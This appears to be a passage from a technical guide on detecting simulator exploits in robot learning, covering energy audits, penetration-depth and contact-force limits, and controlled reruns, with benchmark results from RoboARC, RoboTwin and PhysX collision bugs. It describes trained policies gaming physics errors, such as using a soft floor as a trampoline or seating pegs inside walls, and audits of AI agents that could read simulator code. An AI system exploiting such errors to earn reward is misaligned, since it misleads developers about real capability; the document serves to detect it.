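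The integrator also causes a small residual, which sets a lower limit on the leaks that an audit can detect. Robots normally gain and lose energy all the time, so engine testers switch off everything that could change it. In SimBenchmark's *ANYmal energy test*, a four-legged robot falls through the air with its motors, damping, joint limits and contacts disabled, and its total energy should stay constant. SimBenchmark's *ANYmal momentum test* keeps the contacts but removes friction, and checks whether total momentum survives a collision. A third test uses balls that should bounce without losing energy. SimBenchmark rates each engine from one to five on a combination of speed and accuracy:

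| Engine | Energy, falling robot | Momentum, colliding robot | Energy, bouncing balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Runge–Kutta | 5 | 4 | Not possible |
| RaiSim | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| MuJoCo, Euler | 3 | 2 | Not possible |
| Bullet | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ODE | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| DART | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last test excluded MuJoCo because that engine offered no control over how elastic a contact is. ODE's results show that an engine can preserve momentum well but energy poorly. ODE tracks every link as a separate body, which makes momentum easy to preserve but slows the simulation. Erez and colleagues also found that engines of this type preserved linear momentum best in a test with a floating humanoid. Runge–Kutta integration preserved energy best, by orders of magnitude.

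SimBenchmark used old engine versions and set ERP to zero in nearly all its tests, so its ratings are of little use for judging the leak from constraint correction in a typical training setup. A developer can repeat the falling test with the current robot and settings. Under semi-implicit Euler, a freely falling body loses ½ × mass × g² × timestep² in every timestep. For a 15 kg robot and a 2 ms timestep, the loss reaches 0.4 J in 0.3 seconds, enough to hide a gain of 0.3 J. Halving the timestep halves the total loss over the same period.

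Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured how large such an error must be for an energy check to detect it. In Acrobot, another standard task, a two-link arm has to swing itself up. They calculated its energy with the correct masses and lengths, so a wrong value in the simulator should make the calculated energy drift. At Acrobot's usual timestep of 0.2 seconds, the energy drifted by 0.36% even in the correct simulator, and the test could not detect a 30% error in a link's mass. At 0.05 seconds, the drift fell to 0.0004%, and the test detected errors of 0.1%. These systems have no contacts, and the method does not cover walking robots.

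### RoboARC's stress test

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used energy accounts to check the whole of *RoboARC*, a benchmark of 90 manipulation tasks in MuJoCo, such as untying a rope or freeing a ring from two horseshoes. In one version, AI agents that write code can read the simulator's code and reset the scene as often as they like, which gives them many chances to find an exploit.

Before release, Wang and colleagues ran 46,662 episodes in which they tried to break the puzzle scenes. They drove the robots in six ways:

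- random target positions
- deliberate pulling, twisting, ramming and throwing of parts
- altered copies of recorded commands
- a correct solution, cut off at a random point and disturbed
- rhythmic commands at up to 20 Hz
- an optimizer that tries many command sequences, keeps those closest to a breakdown and varies them

The optimizer is the closest to a training algorithm, because it builds on small errors that random motion would reach but not pursue.

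A program called the stress observer reports a breakdown if the scene's energy exceeds the robot's work by more than 0.1 J, if a part's speed jumps without a cause, or if stored energy suddenly accelerates a part to more than 3 m/s. It also reports contacts deeper than 10 mm and numbers that are no longer finite. Wang and colleagues kept 50 command sequences that had triggered faults earlier in development, and a scene must complete all 50 without a breakdown.

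The speed limit is useful because 0.1 J can throw a 10 g can at 4.5 m/s but moves a 1 kg part at only 0.45 m/s. The 3 m/s limit is therefore stricter for light objects, and the energy limit is stricter for heavy ones.

No stress episode produced a success that the task's rules don't allow. Wang and colleagues then replayed some of the puzzle runs that AI agents had solved. The observer recorded full energy accounts for 119 of them and detected no breakdown. Even if the 119 were a random sample, this result would be compatible with breakdowns in up to about 2.5% of solved runs.

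The observer marked 11 runs for violent motion. In five, a link of a rope, cord or chain moved faster than 3 m/s. In the other six, a robot arm pressed on a fixture with 2.5 to 7.5 kN, which the rules allow. Such a force would barely show up in the energy accounts, because pressing on something that doesn't move does no work.

### Exploits that balance

A policy can also exploit a gain that is too small to trigger an alarm on its own. In SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test*, the energy of perfectly elastic balls rose slightly over time because of errors in the contact impulses. The slow push from MuJoCo's floor, described in the first section, adds 0.03 J each time, well below RoboARC's limit. A robot that gets this push four times a second gains 2.4 J in 20 seconds, as much as the can. Summing energy over long windows helps because a steady leak grows in proportion to time, while random errors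 partly cancel. But a walking robot may lose 20 watts to damping and impacts, and a leak of 0.12 watts will not show in the total. Checking the energy of each contact separately can still reveal it. Erez and colleagues note that game engines add artificial damping to keep simulations stable. This damping hides leaks in the same way.

Some contact errors add no energy, so the audit misses them. The 1 kg foot that lands at 3 m/s has 4.5 J of kinetic energy. It should stop, but under idealized hard contact it rebounds with 3.1 J. The residual is −1.4 J, which the audit does not flag, although a hopping policy could depend on the bounce. The audit also misses a ball that passes through a board at constant speed, because the ball's energy does not change.

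A simulation's energy can balance even when its momentum doesn't. PhysX and Havok once ignored Coriolis forces. These forces do no work on a single free body, so leaving them out keeps its energy correct but makes the direction of its angular momentum drift. The hide-and-seek agents that pushed against nothing are another example. If a 50 kg agent in midair accelerates horizontally from rest to 2 m/s, it gains 100 J. If the audit counts the agent's push as motor work, it records 100 J of work and the energy balances. But the agent's horizontal momentum rises from 0 to 100 kg·m/s, which is impossible without something outside the agent to push on.

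A momentum check compares the change in total momentum with the outside forces multiplied by the time they act. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated 3D scenes, allows momentum to change by at most 5% in a collision. For elastic collisions, it also requires that at least 95% of the kinetic energy remain, but sets no upper limit, so the rule as written would accept a collision that created energy. Its rule for soft bodies and fluids is closer to an audit because it requires that energy only fall.

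The audit does not detect excess friction. If a foot grips the floor without sliding, friction does no work, whether the coefficient is 0.5 or 0.8. If the foot slides, a higher coefficient removes more energy and makes the residual more negative.

A simulated motor that delivers more power than the real one can also pass an energy audit, as long as the audit includes the motor's work. The simulated knee from the earlier example delivers 40 N·m at 20 radians per second, or 800 watts. In 50 ms it does 40 J of work and the robot gains up to 40 J, so the energy balances. The real motor could supply only 15 J in that time, but detecting this requires checking the motor's limits.

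The audit misses a wrong mass if it takes the mass from the same file as the simulator. If that file lists a 2 kg box as 0.2 kg, a simulated arm does about 1 J of work lifting it half a meter, and the audit calculates a matching energy gain of about 1 J. If the developer weighs the real box and uses 2 kg in the audit, the calculated gain becomes 9.8 J and the residual is +8.8 J. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's test finds wrong masses this way and requires only a set of scales.

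### Energy penalties in the reward

Many developers subtract a penalty for motor power from the reward to encourage efficient movement. The penalty doesn't replace an energy audit, and it can make exploits more rewarding. For example, a 15 kg robot needs 14.7 J to hop 10 cm. If a simulation error causes the floor to supply 10 J of that, the motors supply only 4.7 J and the penalty falls by about two thirds.

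A reward based on energy does not reveal that the physics is wrong either. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael rewarded Acrobot for approaching a target energy, which sped up learning considerably. When they derived the energy formula from a simulator with a mass error of 10%, 30% or 100%, the policy learned just as fast.

Penalizing the energy residual in the reward would reduce injected energy, but it would also train the policy to stay just under the alarm threshold. The developer would then need another check for exploits, as they would if they had used a second physics engine in training.

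### Classes caught and missed

| Class of exploit | Caught if | Missed if |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error | A fast-spinning limb gains more energy than the motors supply | Damping removes the extra energy and the audit doesn't count losses |
| Contact-solver error | The engine throws apart bodies that nothing pushed together | A foot bounces when it should stop, or a ball passes through a board |
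| Friction error | The friction approximation adds energy to a sliding body | The coefficient is too high |
| Impossible actuation | The audit's list of motors and outside forces doesn't include the push | The audit counts the impossible motor's work in full |
| Error in the robot or scene description | The audit uses separately measured masses | The audit uses the simulator's own masses |
| Missing physics | Almost never | The model leaves out backlash, heat or damage |

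## Measuring penetration depth and contact force

An energy audit misses a peg that rests inside the wall of its hole and an arm that pushes hard on a fixture, because neither does any work. A developer can detect both by recording how far bodies overlap and how hard they press on each other, and setting a limit for each.

### What an engine reports

When two bodies overlap at several points, their penetration depth is the overlap at the deepest one. Impulse is the contact force multiplied by the time it acts, in newton-seconds (N·s), and equals the change in momentum. The solvers that Le Lidec and colleagues describe calculate an impulse for each timestep, so dividing that impulse by the timestep's length gives the average force over the timestep.

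Penetration depth and contact force are more closely linked in some engines than in others. In MuJoCo, the impulse grows with the depth, according to *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018), while DART solves for forces that leave no overlap at the next timestep. A foot in DART can therefore press hard with almost no overlap, so the developer needs to measure both depth and force.

A simulator's standard contact readings may not include penetration depth. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for training robot hands and the simulators they use. Isaac Lab's contact sensor reports force, duration and an average contact point, but not depth. The papers that reported how far a hand sank into an object did not measure it in the physics simulation that produced the motion.

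A developer can calculate penetration depth from the shapes and positions of the bodies. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) scattered 1,000 points on and inside a simulated peg, checked which ones lay inside the socket's material, and used the depth of the deepest one.

### Why some overlap is normal

Le Lidec and colleagues explain that an engine with fixed timesteps can't avoid overlap unless it moves the bodies apart and checks for collisions again, which is usually too slow. *DeVI* (2026) adds that solvers stop after a fixed number of iterations and leave contacts imperfectly resolved, especially when many fingers touch an object at once.

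Soft contact also produces overlap by design. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021) gives MuJoCo's rule as a weighted average. With r for the overlap, v for the speed at which it grows, and w for a weight just below 1:

acceleration into the surface = (1 − w) × acceleration without contact − w × (k × r + b × v)

For an object at rest, the acceleration and v are zero and the acceleration without contact is g, so

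r = (1 − w) × g / (w × k)

MuJoCo's default time constant of 20 ms gives k = 1/0.02² = 2,500 per second squared. With w = 0.95, the object rests 0.21 mm inside the table, whatever its mass. If a finger presses a 100 g object down with 10 N, the acceleration it would have without contact rises from 9.8 to 110 m/s², and the depth increases to 2.3 mm. A foot that lands at 1 m/s sinks about 7 mm before it stops. These motions are all legitimate, and their penetration depths depend on the contact settings.

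### Reading every timestep

A policy usually acts much less often than the engine computes contacts. Most RoboARC puzzles run at one command every 25 ms, while the grader reads contacts every 2.5 ms. An overlap that lasts for one reading has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a log kept at the control rate. The ejections that Zhou and colleagues studied also lasted a single 4 ms timestep and fell between two camera frames.

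Full recording slows the simulation. Zhou and colleagues' monitor adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing to each timestep, so a 20-second rollout takes about 40 to 60 seconds longer. Storing only the largest depth and the total impulse since the last command produces much less data and still catches short events.

### Why peak force misleads

Suppose a 5 kg foot lands at 1 m/s and the solver stops it within one timestep. The impulse is 5 kg × 1 m/s = 5 N·s at any timestep, but the force is not:

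| Timestep | Peak force | Average force over 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 1,250 N | 250 N |
| 2 ms | 2,500 N | 250 N |
| 1 ms | 5,000 N | 250 N |

With a limit of 2,000 N, this landing would pass at a 4 ms timestep but fail at 1 ms. Soft contact spreads the deceleration over many timesteps, so the peak force depends mainly on the contact's time constant. With MuJoCo's default time constant, the peak would be about 500 N.

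Impulse, or average force over a fixed window, is a steadier measure. The window must be long enough to contain the whole landing but not much longer. A foot that supports a 50 kg robot for one second receives 490 N·s from the robot's weight alone, which would hide a landing impulse of 5 N·s.

Impulse can also reveal the false bounce of the 1 kg foot, which the energy audit missed. Stopping the foot from 3 m/s takes 3 N·s, but the floor delivers 5.5 N·s because it also throws the foot back up at 2.5 m/s.

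### Exploits that depth and force exposed

In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated gripper to lower a cylinder with a 35 mm radius into a container with a 40 mm inner radius. The reward counted downward motion and reaching the target depth, but not overlap. After 20 rounds of training in Bullet, the policy succeeded about 75% of the time.

After 30 rounds, Chen and colleagues ran 200 tests and recorded the cylinder's final position whenever the policy succeeded. The cylinder fits only if its center is within 5 mm of the container's center. In Bullet, 95% of the recorded positions were farther out, so the cylinder was partly inside the wall. If the success rate was still about 75%, only about 4% of all attempts ended in a physically possible success. They also trained a policy in Midas, their own engine, which prevents overlap. That policy succeeded more than 90% of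 the time, and every final position was physically possible.

Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024) found a similar exploit in walking. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, they trained a four-legged robot with several contact models. One treated the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 12,000 N/m and a damping of 3 N·s/m. This model gave the highest reward and the deepest average penetration, because the policies used the floor as a trampoline.

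Suppose a 30 kg robot's four feet each sink 20 mm into the simulated floor. The floor then stores about 2.4 J under each foot, and the four together hold enough energy to lift the robot by about 33 mm. If damping is well below the roughly 600 N·s/m needed to prevent a bounce, the floor returns nearly all of this energy. An energy audit that counts soft contacts as springs, as it should, would find nothing wrong. The penetration depth would still show the problem, because a laboratory floor doesn't give way by 20 mm.

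When Schwarke and colleagues ran a trampoline policy under hard contact, the robot fell after a few timesteps. Policies trained under hard contact learned about as quickly and walked without the trampoline jumps, although some placed their feet oddly. The jumps therefore count as an exploit under the retraining test, because they disappeared when policies were trained without the soft floor.

Force was the better signal for the grasping policy that Iqbal, Tremblay and colleagues trained in *Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping* (2019). The policy pressed the gripper down on top of an object until the fingers snapped into place around it, which rigid objects wouldn't allow. They stopped this by penalizing contact force on the fingertips before the grasp. A developer could also measure that force to detect the exploit, because a gripper that fits around an object properly needs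 little force before it closes.

### Depth relative to size and clearance

A penetration depth of 1 mm hardly matters under a walking robot's foot, but it is half the thickness of a 2 mm cup wall. For parts that must fit together, the natural comparison is with the clearance, the gap that the design leaves between them. Tang and colleagues used pegs with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm and counted successes under several depth limits, from 0.5 mm to no limit.

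The paper's most successful policy was trained with two rules: episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap did not count toward learning, and the reward in the rest shrank as overlap deepened. It succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6% of trials, depending on the overlap limit used to judge success, so few of its successes involved more than 0.5 mm of overlap. Policies trained with only one of the rules, or neither, succeeded in less than 40% of trials even with no limit. The comparison therefore shows that the rules helped learning, but not that the other policies were exploiting overlap.

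A developer can repeat this test on any finished policy. If the success rate falls sharply as the limit tightens, the successes depend on overlap. The test is less independent if the policy was trained with a depth penalty, just as an energy audit is weaker if the policy was trained with a penalty on the energy residual.

The developer can also run the policy and a trusted reference motion in the same scene and check whether the policy causes noticeably deeper penetration. This comparison is especially useful in soft contact, where no depth is obviously correct.

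### RoboARC's contact rule

The RoboARC grader by Wang and colleagues measures penetration depth in nine families of puzzles with rigid parts. Every 2.5 ms, it reads the depth of the deepest contact between a task part and any other body.

- It gives no credit for a success with a contact deeper than 3 mm at any one reading.
- It gives no credit for a success with a contact deeper than 2 mm for 0.25 seconds, which is 100 readings in a row.
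- It ends the episode at any contact deeper than 10 mm.

Two limits for credit make sense because brief and sustained overlaps have different causes. An impact can briefly push one part into another, while a part that stays 2 mm deep for a quarter of a second may be sliding through a gap that is too small for it.

Wang and colleagues then replayed 250 solved runs and read every contact at intervals of 0.625 ms or less. They included all 87 solved runs that had access to the simulator's code and were less than a tenth as long as the reference solution, which was a good choice because exploits are often shortcuts.

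| | AI agents' solved runs | Reference solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 250 | 50 |
| Median of the deepest contact | 0.29 mm | 0.22 mm |
| Largest depth | 2.13 mm | 2.18 mm |

The short runs had a median penetration depth of only 0.12 mm, so penetration doesn't explain how they saved time. In the run with the deepest penetration, a rope link with a radius of 4 mm sank 2.13 mm into a clamp plate for 25 ms.

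In the nine families with a depth rule, the grader had already rejected successes with deep overlap, so the low depths measured there are partly a result of selection. The other 99 replayed runs came from seven families without the rule, and none would have broken it. Those runs are better evidence that the agents weren't exploiting overlap, at least in these puzzles.

### Hard cases

The two yardsticks can disagree. Of 84 replayed runs on tasks with a documented clearance, six had a contact deeper than the clearance:

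| Task | Clearance | Depth in the six runs | Deepest reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a bolt into a threaded hole | 0.075 mm | 0.33, 0.40 and 0.44 mm | 0.55 mm |
| Join two interlocking pieces | 0.30 mm | 0.31 mm | 0.04 mm |
| Take a spiked object out of a cage | 0.30 mm | 0.31 and 0.49 mm | 0.59 mm |

Only the run with the interlocking pieces went deeper than both the clearance and the reference solutions, and it exceeded the clearance by 0.01 mm. A part pressed hard against one wall can sink into it and still be small enough for the hole, so none of the six runs is a clear exploit. But the bolt's reference solution is a weak standard because it too overlapped by several times the clearance. The bolt successes show that the agent found the right motion, but they are poor evidence that a real bolt would fit with 0.075 mm to spare.

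Some overlap represents real deformation. One IKEA scene models the ribs of wooden dowels as a soft layer with a stiffness of 30 N/m, and a side panel overlaps this layer as the robot fits the panel. The overlap reached 4.9 mm in the reference solution and 6 to 10 mm in 4 of the 11 solved runs, close to the depth at which the episode would end. In the two runs that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, the force was at most 0.28 N. A check based on depth alone would raise a false alarm here. I would still worry about the low force, because a real ribbed dowel needs a firm push, and a policy that learned to use a fraction of a newton might not seat the panel.

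Rope needs a penetration limit relative to its thickness. Once a link's center line enters another body, the engine may push the link out on the far side, letting the rope pass through. The center line enters at a depth equal to the link's radius, so 1 mm of penetration is harmless for a thick rope but can let a fine fiber pass through. In 63 replayed runs with ropes, cords and fibers, no center line entered another body. The deepest contact, where a finger pressed on a cord, reached 81% of the radius, and two links never overlapped by more than 21% of their combined radii.

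Large forces are also hard to interpret. RoboARC's rules allowed presses of 2.5 to 7.5 kN, which, if sustained, equal the weight of 250 to 760 kg and could wreck a real arm. But a 3 kg link that stops from 1 m/s within a 0.625 ms timestep also receives 4.8 kN, so a reading in this range may be an ordinary bump. The impulse over 20 ms would distinguish them, since the bump delivers 3 N·s and the sustained push delivers 50 to 150 N·s.

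### What depth and force miss

Policies can learn to exploit overlap, false impulses, or contacts that stick when they should slide, according to *Physical AI* (2026). This erroneous sticking can occur even when penetration depth and contact force look normal.

In RoboLab, a benchmark that runs on PhysX, Zhou and colleagues looked for objects that followed an open gripper. They flagged an episode if, half a second after the gripper opened, the object touched only the fingers and then moved at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In 10 of the 20 they checked by eye, the object was stuck to the gripper or passing through it. The rule doesn't use depth, so it can detect sticking without overlap. Overlap sometimes causes the sticking. In Bullet, Chen and colleagues' gripper pushed a jaw through a thin cup and couldn't let go.

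A wrong friction coefficient also leaves penetration depth unchanged. To detect the error, the developer can divide the friction force by the force pressing the surfaces together. For the first section's 37° gait, this ratio is 0.75, more than a laboratory floor with a coefficient of 0.6 can provide. The developer can also use this ratio to detect the extra diagonal grip in engines with a square friction limit.

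Depth and force readings can miss impossible contacts. If the developer has switched off collisions between two legs, the legs can pass through each other while the recorded depth stays at zero. If a mug's collision shape fills the opening in its handle, the gripper can press on that invisible block and record a normal depth and force. Calculating depth from accurate shapes instead of the engine's collision shapes would reveal both errors.

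Low penetration depth doesn't show that a grasp is good. *Human Universal Grasping* (2026) points out that an object touching only the back of the palm has almost no penetration. Averaging signed distances can also mislead, since a grasp 10 cm inside the object and another 10 cm outside average to zero. The paper therefore reports the share of grasps that overlap the object and averages depth over only those grasps.

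The reading itself can be false, as when PhysX reports an overlap between shapes that aren't touching. An independent calculation from the shapes would expose this too. In RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that 24 of the 38 deep contacts they checked belonged to real artifacts, compared with 8 of the 62 contacts shallower than 3 mm. A threshold that excluded the shallow contacts would remove 54 false alarms but miss a quarter of the real artifacts.

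Some deep penetration readings are real but don't indicate an exploit. In LIBERO, a MuJoCo benchmark, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place an object inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes the objects out, and they come to rest before the policy acts. One policy succeeded in 96.2% of episodes that began this way and 94.8% of the others, so the overlap hardly affected its success rate. The developer can avoid these false alarms by letting the scene settle before recording. Settling won't remove the false alarms caused by modeling soft objects as rigid. In an example from *Human Universal Grasping*, a correct grasp on a pillow lies almost entirely inside the pillow's rigid model.

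### Classes caught and missed

| Class of exploit | Caught if | Missed if |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error | The extra speed causes an unusually large impulse at contact | The limb gains energy in the air |
| Contact-solver error | A peg ends up inside a wall, or a foot bounces when it should stop | An object sticks at normal depth, or a ball skips a thin board between timesteps |
| Friction error | The ratio of friction to pressure exceeds what the real surface allows | The developer checks only depth and pressure |
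| Impossible actuation | A motor presses with more force than the real one could | An agent pushes itself through the air without touching anything |
| Error in the robot or scene description | The developer calculates depth from accurate shapes | The gripper presses normally on a block that should be air |
| Missing physics | The landing impulse exceeds what the real gearbox can survive | The model leaves out backlash or heat |

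## Changing one simulator setting in a recorded episode

A deep overlap or a violent contact can occur in an episode without deciding how it ends. In LIBERO, for example, objects that started inside the floor or table hardly affected the policy's success rate. To find out whether an artifact decided a particular episode, a developer can play the episode again without the artifact. This is a controlled rerun:

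1. Record an episode, including every motor command and whether it succeeded.
2. Apply the recorded commands again from the same start, and confirm that the replay matches the recording exactly.
3. Apply them once more, but change one simulator setting shortly before the suspicious event.
4. Judge the new ending by the same success criterion.

The two replays are identical until the setting changes, so any later difference comes from that change.

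| Recorded outcome | Outcome after the change | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | The success depended on the artifact, so it may be an exploit |
| Success | Success | The artifact didn't matter |
| Failure | Success | The artifact spoiled a sound attempt |
| Failure | Failure | The attempt would have failed anyway |

Rerunning the policy can't isolate one event in this way, because many policies choose their actions partly at random. Zhou and colleagues took 21 failures in which the simulator had thrown a can out of a basket, and let the policy take over one second before the first throw. The policy succeeded in 10 of the 21 with the physics unchanged and in 15 with a cap on the can's speed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Without the test under unchanged physics, a developer might have credited all 15 successes to the cap.

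Recorded commands soon stop fitting the situation once the physics changes, so a controlled rerun makes the change late and keeps it brief.

### Finding the event

SimuGuard, a tool that Zhou and colleagues released in October 2026, automates the procedure for five robot benchmarks. Before each timestep it saves the motor commands, and afterward it saves the contacts and every body's position and velocity. All 59 object paths checked were identical with recording on and off.

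The tool then looks for objects that move faster than gravity or the robot can explain. It does so in three stages, with these thresholds for a 4 ms timestep:

1. Find sudden motion at a contact. The object was in contact with something during the previous 40 ms. Its speed is now above 0.5 m/s, and its velocity changed by 0.35 m/s or more in a single timestep, which is an acceleration of about 9 g. It then covers at least 4 cm in the next 240 ms, and either flies free for 16 ms or keeps colliding violently with its container.
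2. Discard falls. An object that drops a height z reaches a speed of √(2gz). The event stays only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times that. After a 5 cm drop, for instance, the object would have to exceed 1.5 m/s.
3. Discard motion that the robot passes on through another body. The event stays only if the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as that body did.

### Why the replay starts at the first timestep

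Each event lasts a single timestep, but PhysX doesn't allow users to save the simulation just before the event and restart there. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* explains that the engine carries internal contact data from one timestep to the next and that users can't currently save this data with the scene. It recommends restarting from the beginning. SimuGuard therefore rebuilds the scene from its random seed, the number that fixes the starting state, and applies the recorded commands from the first timestep. In one episode the can flew out near timestep 11,000, so testing a 4 ms event meant replaying 44 seconds of motion.

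MuJoCo can restart an episode from the middle, but only if the developer also saves the solver's warm start, the previous accelerations that it uses as a first guess. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a different guess has almost no effect on a single timestep, but in many systems the small differences grow exponentially. LIBERO's software overwrites this guess during the run. Zhou and colleagues restored the recorded guess in 400 LIBERO episodes, and all 400 replayed exactly. None of the 33 episodes they replayed without restoring it did.

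Even a perfect replay of the motion can give the wrong outcome. In RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the success check uses how far the robot was told to open its gripper, which isn't part of the physics. Until the replay restored that value too, only 7 of 12 outcomes matched the recording.

The act of changing a setting can also disturb the simulation, whatever the new value is. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* warns that changing parameters during a run on a graphics processor may reorder its calculations and alter the last digits of the results. A developer can test for this by rerunning the episode and reassigning the setting the value it already has. If the path still diverges, the setting's new value isn't the cause.

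### From a false contact to a bug

The thrown can shows how far reruns can trace a cause. In RoboTwin, LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, put the can in the basket and let go. PhysX then registered the false overlap described earlier and threw the can out. The median false overlap was 21.5 mm over 99 such events. In 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two parts that supposedly overlapped were a median of 15 mm apart.

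They reran episodes from one timestep before the event. Clearing the engine's stored contact data removed the false contact, and so did reducing the distance at which PhysX starts to generate contacts. This suggested the fault was in collision detection, so they ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions and traced the error through that code.

PhysX treats the can and basket as sets of small convex pieces. For each nearby pair, an algorithm called GJK searches for the two closest points. It works with triangles and has to discard any that are so thin that they are practically lines. PhysX 5.3.1 discards a triangle with sides ab and ac, measured in meters, if

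|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

The length of ab × ac is twice the triangle's area, so the test measures size, not shape. For a right triangle with two 18 mm sides, the squared length is (0.018 × 0.018)² = 1.05 × 10⁻⁷. PhysX discards this triangle even though its corners are nowhere near lying on a line. The pieces of a thin basket wall are about this small.

GJK can stop at the wrong points after discarding a good triangle. The next routine picks a face on the far side of one piece and counts the gap plus that piece's thickness as overlap. In one episode, PhysX reported 27.5 mm of overlap between pieces that were 21 mm apart.

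PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which discards such a right triangle only if its two shorter sides are less than about 0.35 mm long. With the old threshold, the contact code reproduced all 20 false contacts the team tested. With the new threshold, it produced none of them, and the depths of four real overlaps did not change.

PhysX users had seen similar symptoms before. *PhysX Best Practices*, a guide for the game engine O3DE, warns that an object intersecting the terrain "might rocket into space" and suggests turning off the persistent contact manifold, the contact data that PhysX keeps between timesteps. When Zhou and colleagues turned it off and replayed 37 episodes in which a can was thrown, only 2 still contained an artifact.

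### How three engines remove an overlap

The false contact threw the can so hard because PhysX removed the whole overlap in one timestep. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies that start out overlapping may "explode" for this reason, and recommends limiting how fast the engine separates them. PhysX normally avoids deep overlaps by pushing before the shapes meet, but a false contact is already at full depth when it first appears.

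In a stress test, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 mm. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and traveled 4 cm. The removal time is the overlap divided by the exit speed.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Median exit speed | Removal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
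| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

NVIDIA also suggests using more velocity iterations, which should reduce the added energy. The test increased both velocity and position iterations, and the can left almost twice as fast, so the test doesn't show the effect of increasing velocity iterations alone.

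A simpler test, which included Bullet, pushed the can straight down into the basket's floor. These are its peak speeds on the way out:

| Engine and setting | 10 mm overlap | 20 mm overlap |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, error correction raised to 0.8 | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

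PhysX has the least violent response of the three engines at a 10 mm overlap, but at 20 mm its response is four times as violent as that of the other two at their default settings. A developer who compares engines only on shallow overlaps could therefore mistake PhysX for the safe engine. The settings matter as much as the choice of engine, since changing one setting makes Bullet's response more violent than PhysX's.

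Fixing the false contact does not fix the abrupt removal of overlap, which is a separate error. When a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX, the two actually overlapped by up to 32 mm and the light cube left at 63 m/s, and the new threshold did not change this.

### Results in both directions

Zhou and colleagues first tried changing settings from the start of the episode. Limiting the separation speed this way turned 19 of 21 failures with a thrown can into successes, but it also did so for both failures without one. Changing a setting from the start alters the whole path, so a different outcome is only weak evidence about the artifact.

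They got a cleaner comparison by switching on a limit of 1 m/s only 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. In the long version, the limit applied to every body until the episode ended. In the short version, it applied only to the ejected object and ended 0.2 seconds after the artifact. These are LingBot-VA's results on five RoboTwin tasks that involve baskets or bowls:

| Version | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
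|---|---|---|
| Long | 32 of 40 | 9 of 19 |
| Short | 21 of 40 | 10 of 19 |

The long version can also affect later contacts, which may explain the 11 extra successes, so the short version is the better test of a single event. Replacing the recorded outcomes with the short version's results raises LingBot-VA's score from 216 of 260 episodes (83.1%) to 216 + 21 − 10 = 227 (87.3%).

As a control, they took 133 episodes without an artifact and applied the short limit when the gripper first touched an object. No outcome changed. Since 123 of these episodes were successes, the control shows that the limit rarely makes a good attempt fail, but it provides much less evidence about whether the limit can turn an ordinary failure into a success.

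### How much a changed outcome proves

A controlled rerun can change the outcome even if it doesn't remove the artifact. On the can task, the team tried three changes, each switched on 0.1 seconds before the first artifact and left on:

| Change | Failures that became successes | Can's median peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separation limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
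| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

With more solver iterations, the can still shot out at 11 m/s, yet more than half of the failures became successes. A thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket, and almost any change will make it land somewhere else. So the number of changed outcomes alone is weak evidence that the limit corrected the cause. The drop in speed is much stronger evidence. A developer should check that the artifact has gone, and also rerun each episode with a few changes that shouldn't matter, to see how often the outcome changes by chance.

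The same caution applies to the 10 successes that became failures. Some of those cans may have landed in the basket by luck the first time. In other episodes, the robot may have kept following recorded commands that no longer suited the can's position, whereas the policy would have adjusted.

Replaying recorded commands can make legitimate successes look like exploits. Zhou and colleagues replayed all 260 episodes in PhysX with the new threshold, and 27 of the 197 that had originally succeeded without an artifact failed. The repair had slightly changed ordinary grasps, so every replay drifted from its recording. Under the table at the start of this section, all 27 would count as possible exploits, but the policy hardly ever failed when it ran afresh in the repaired engine.

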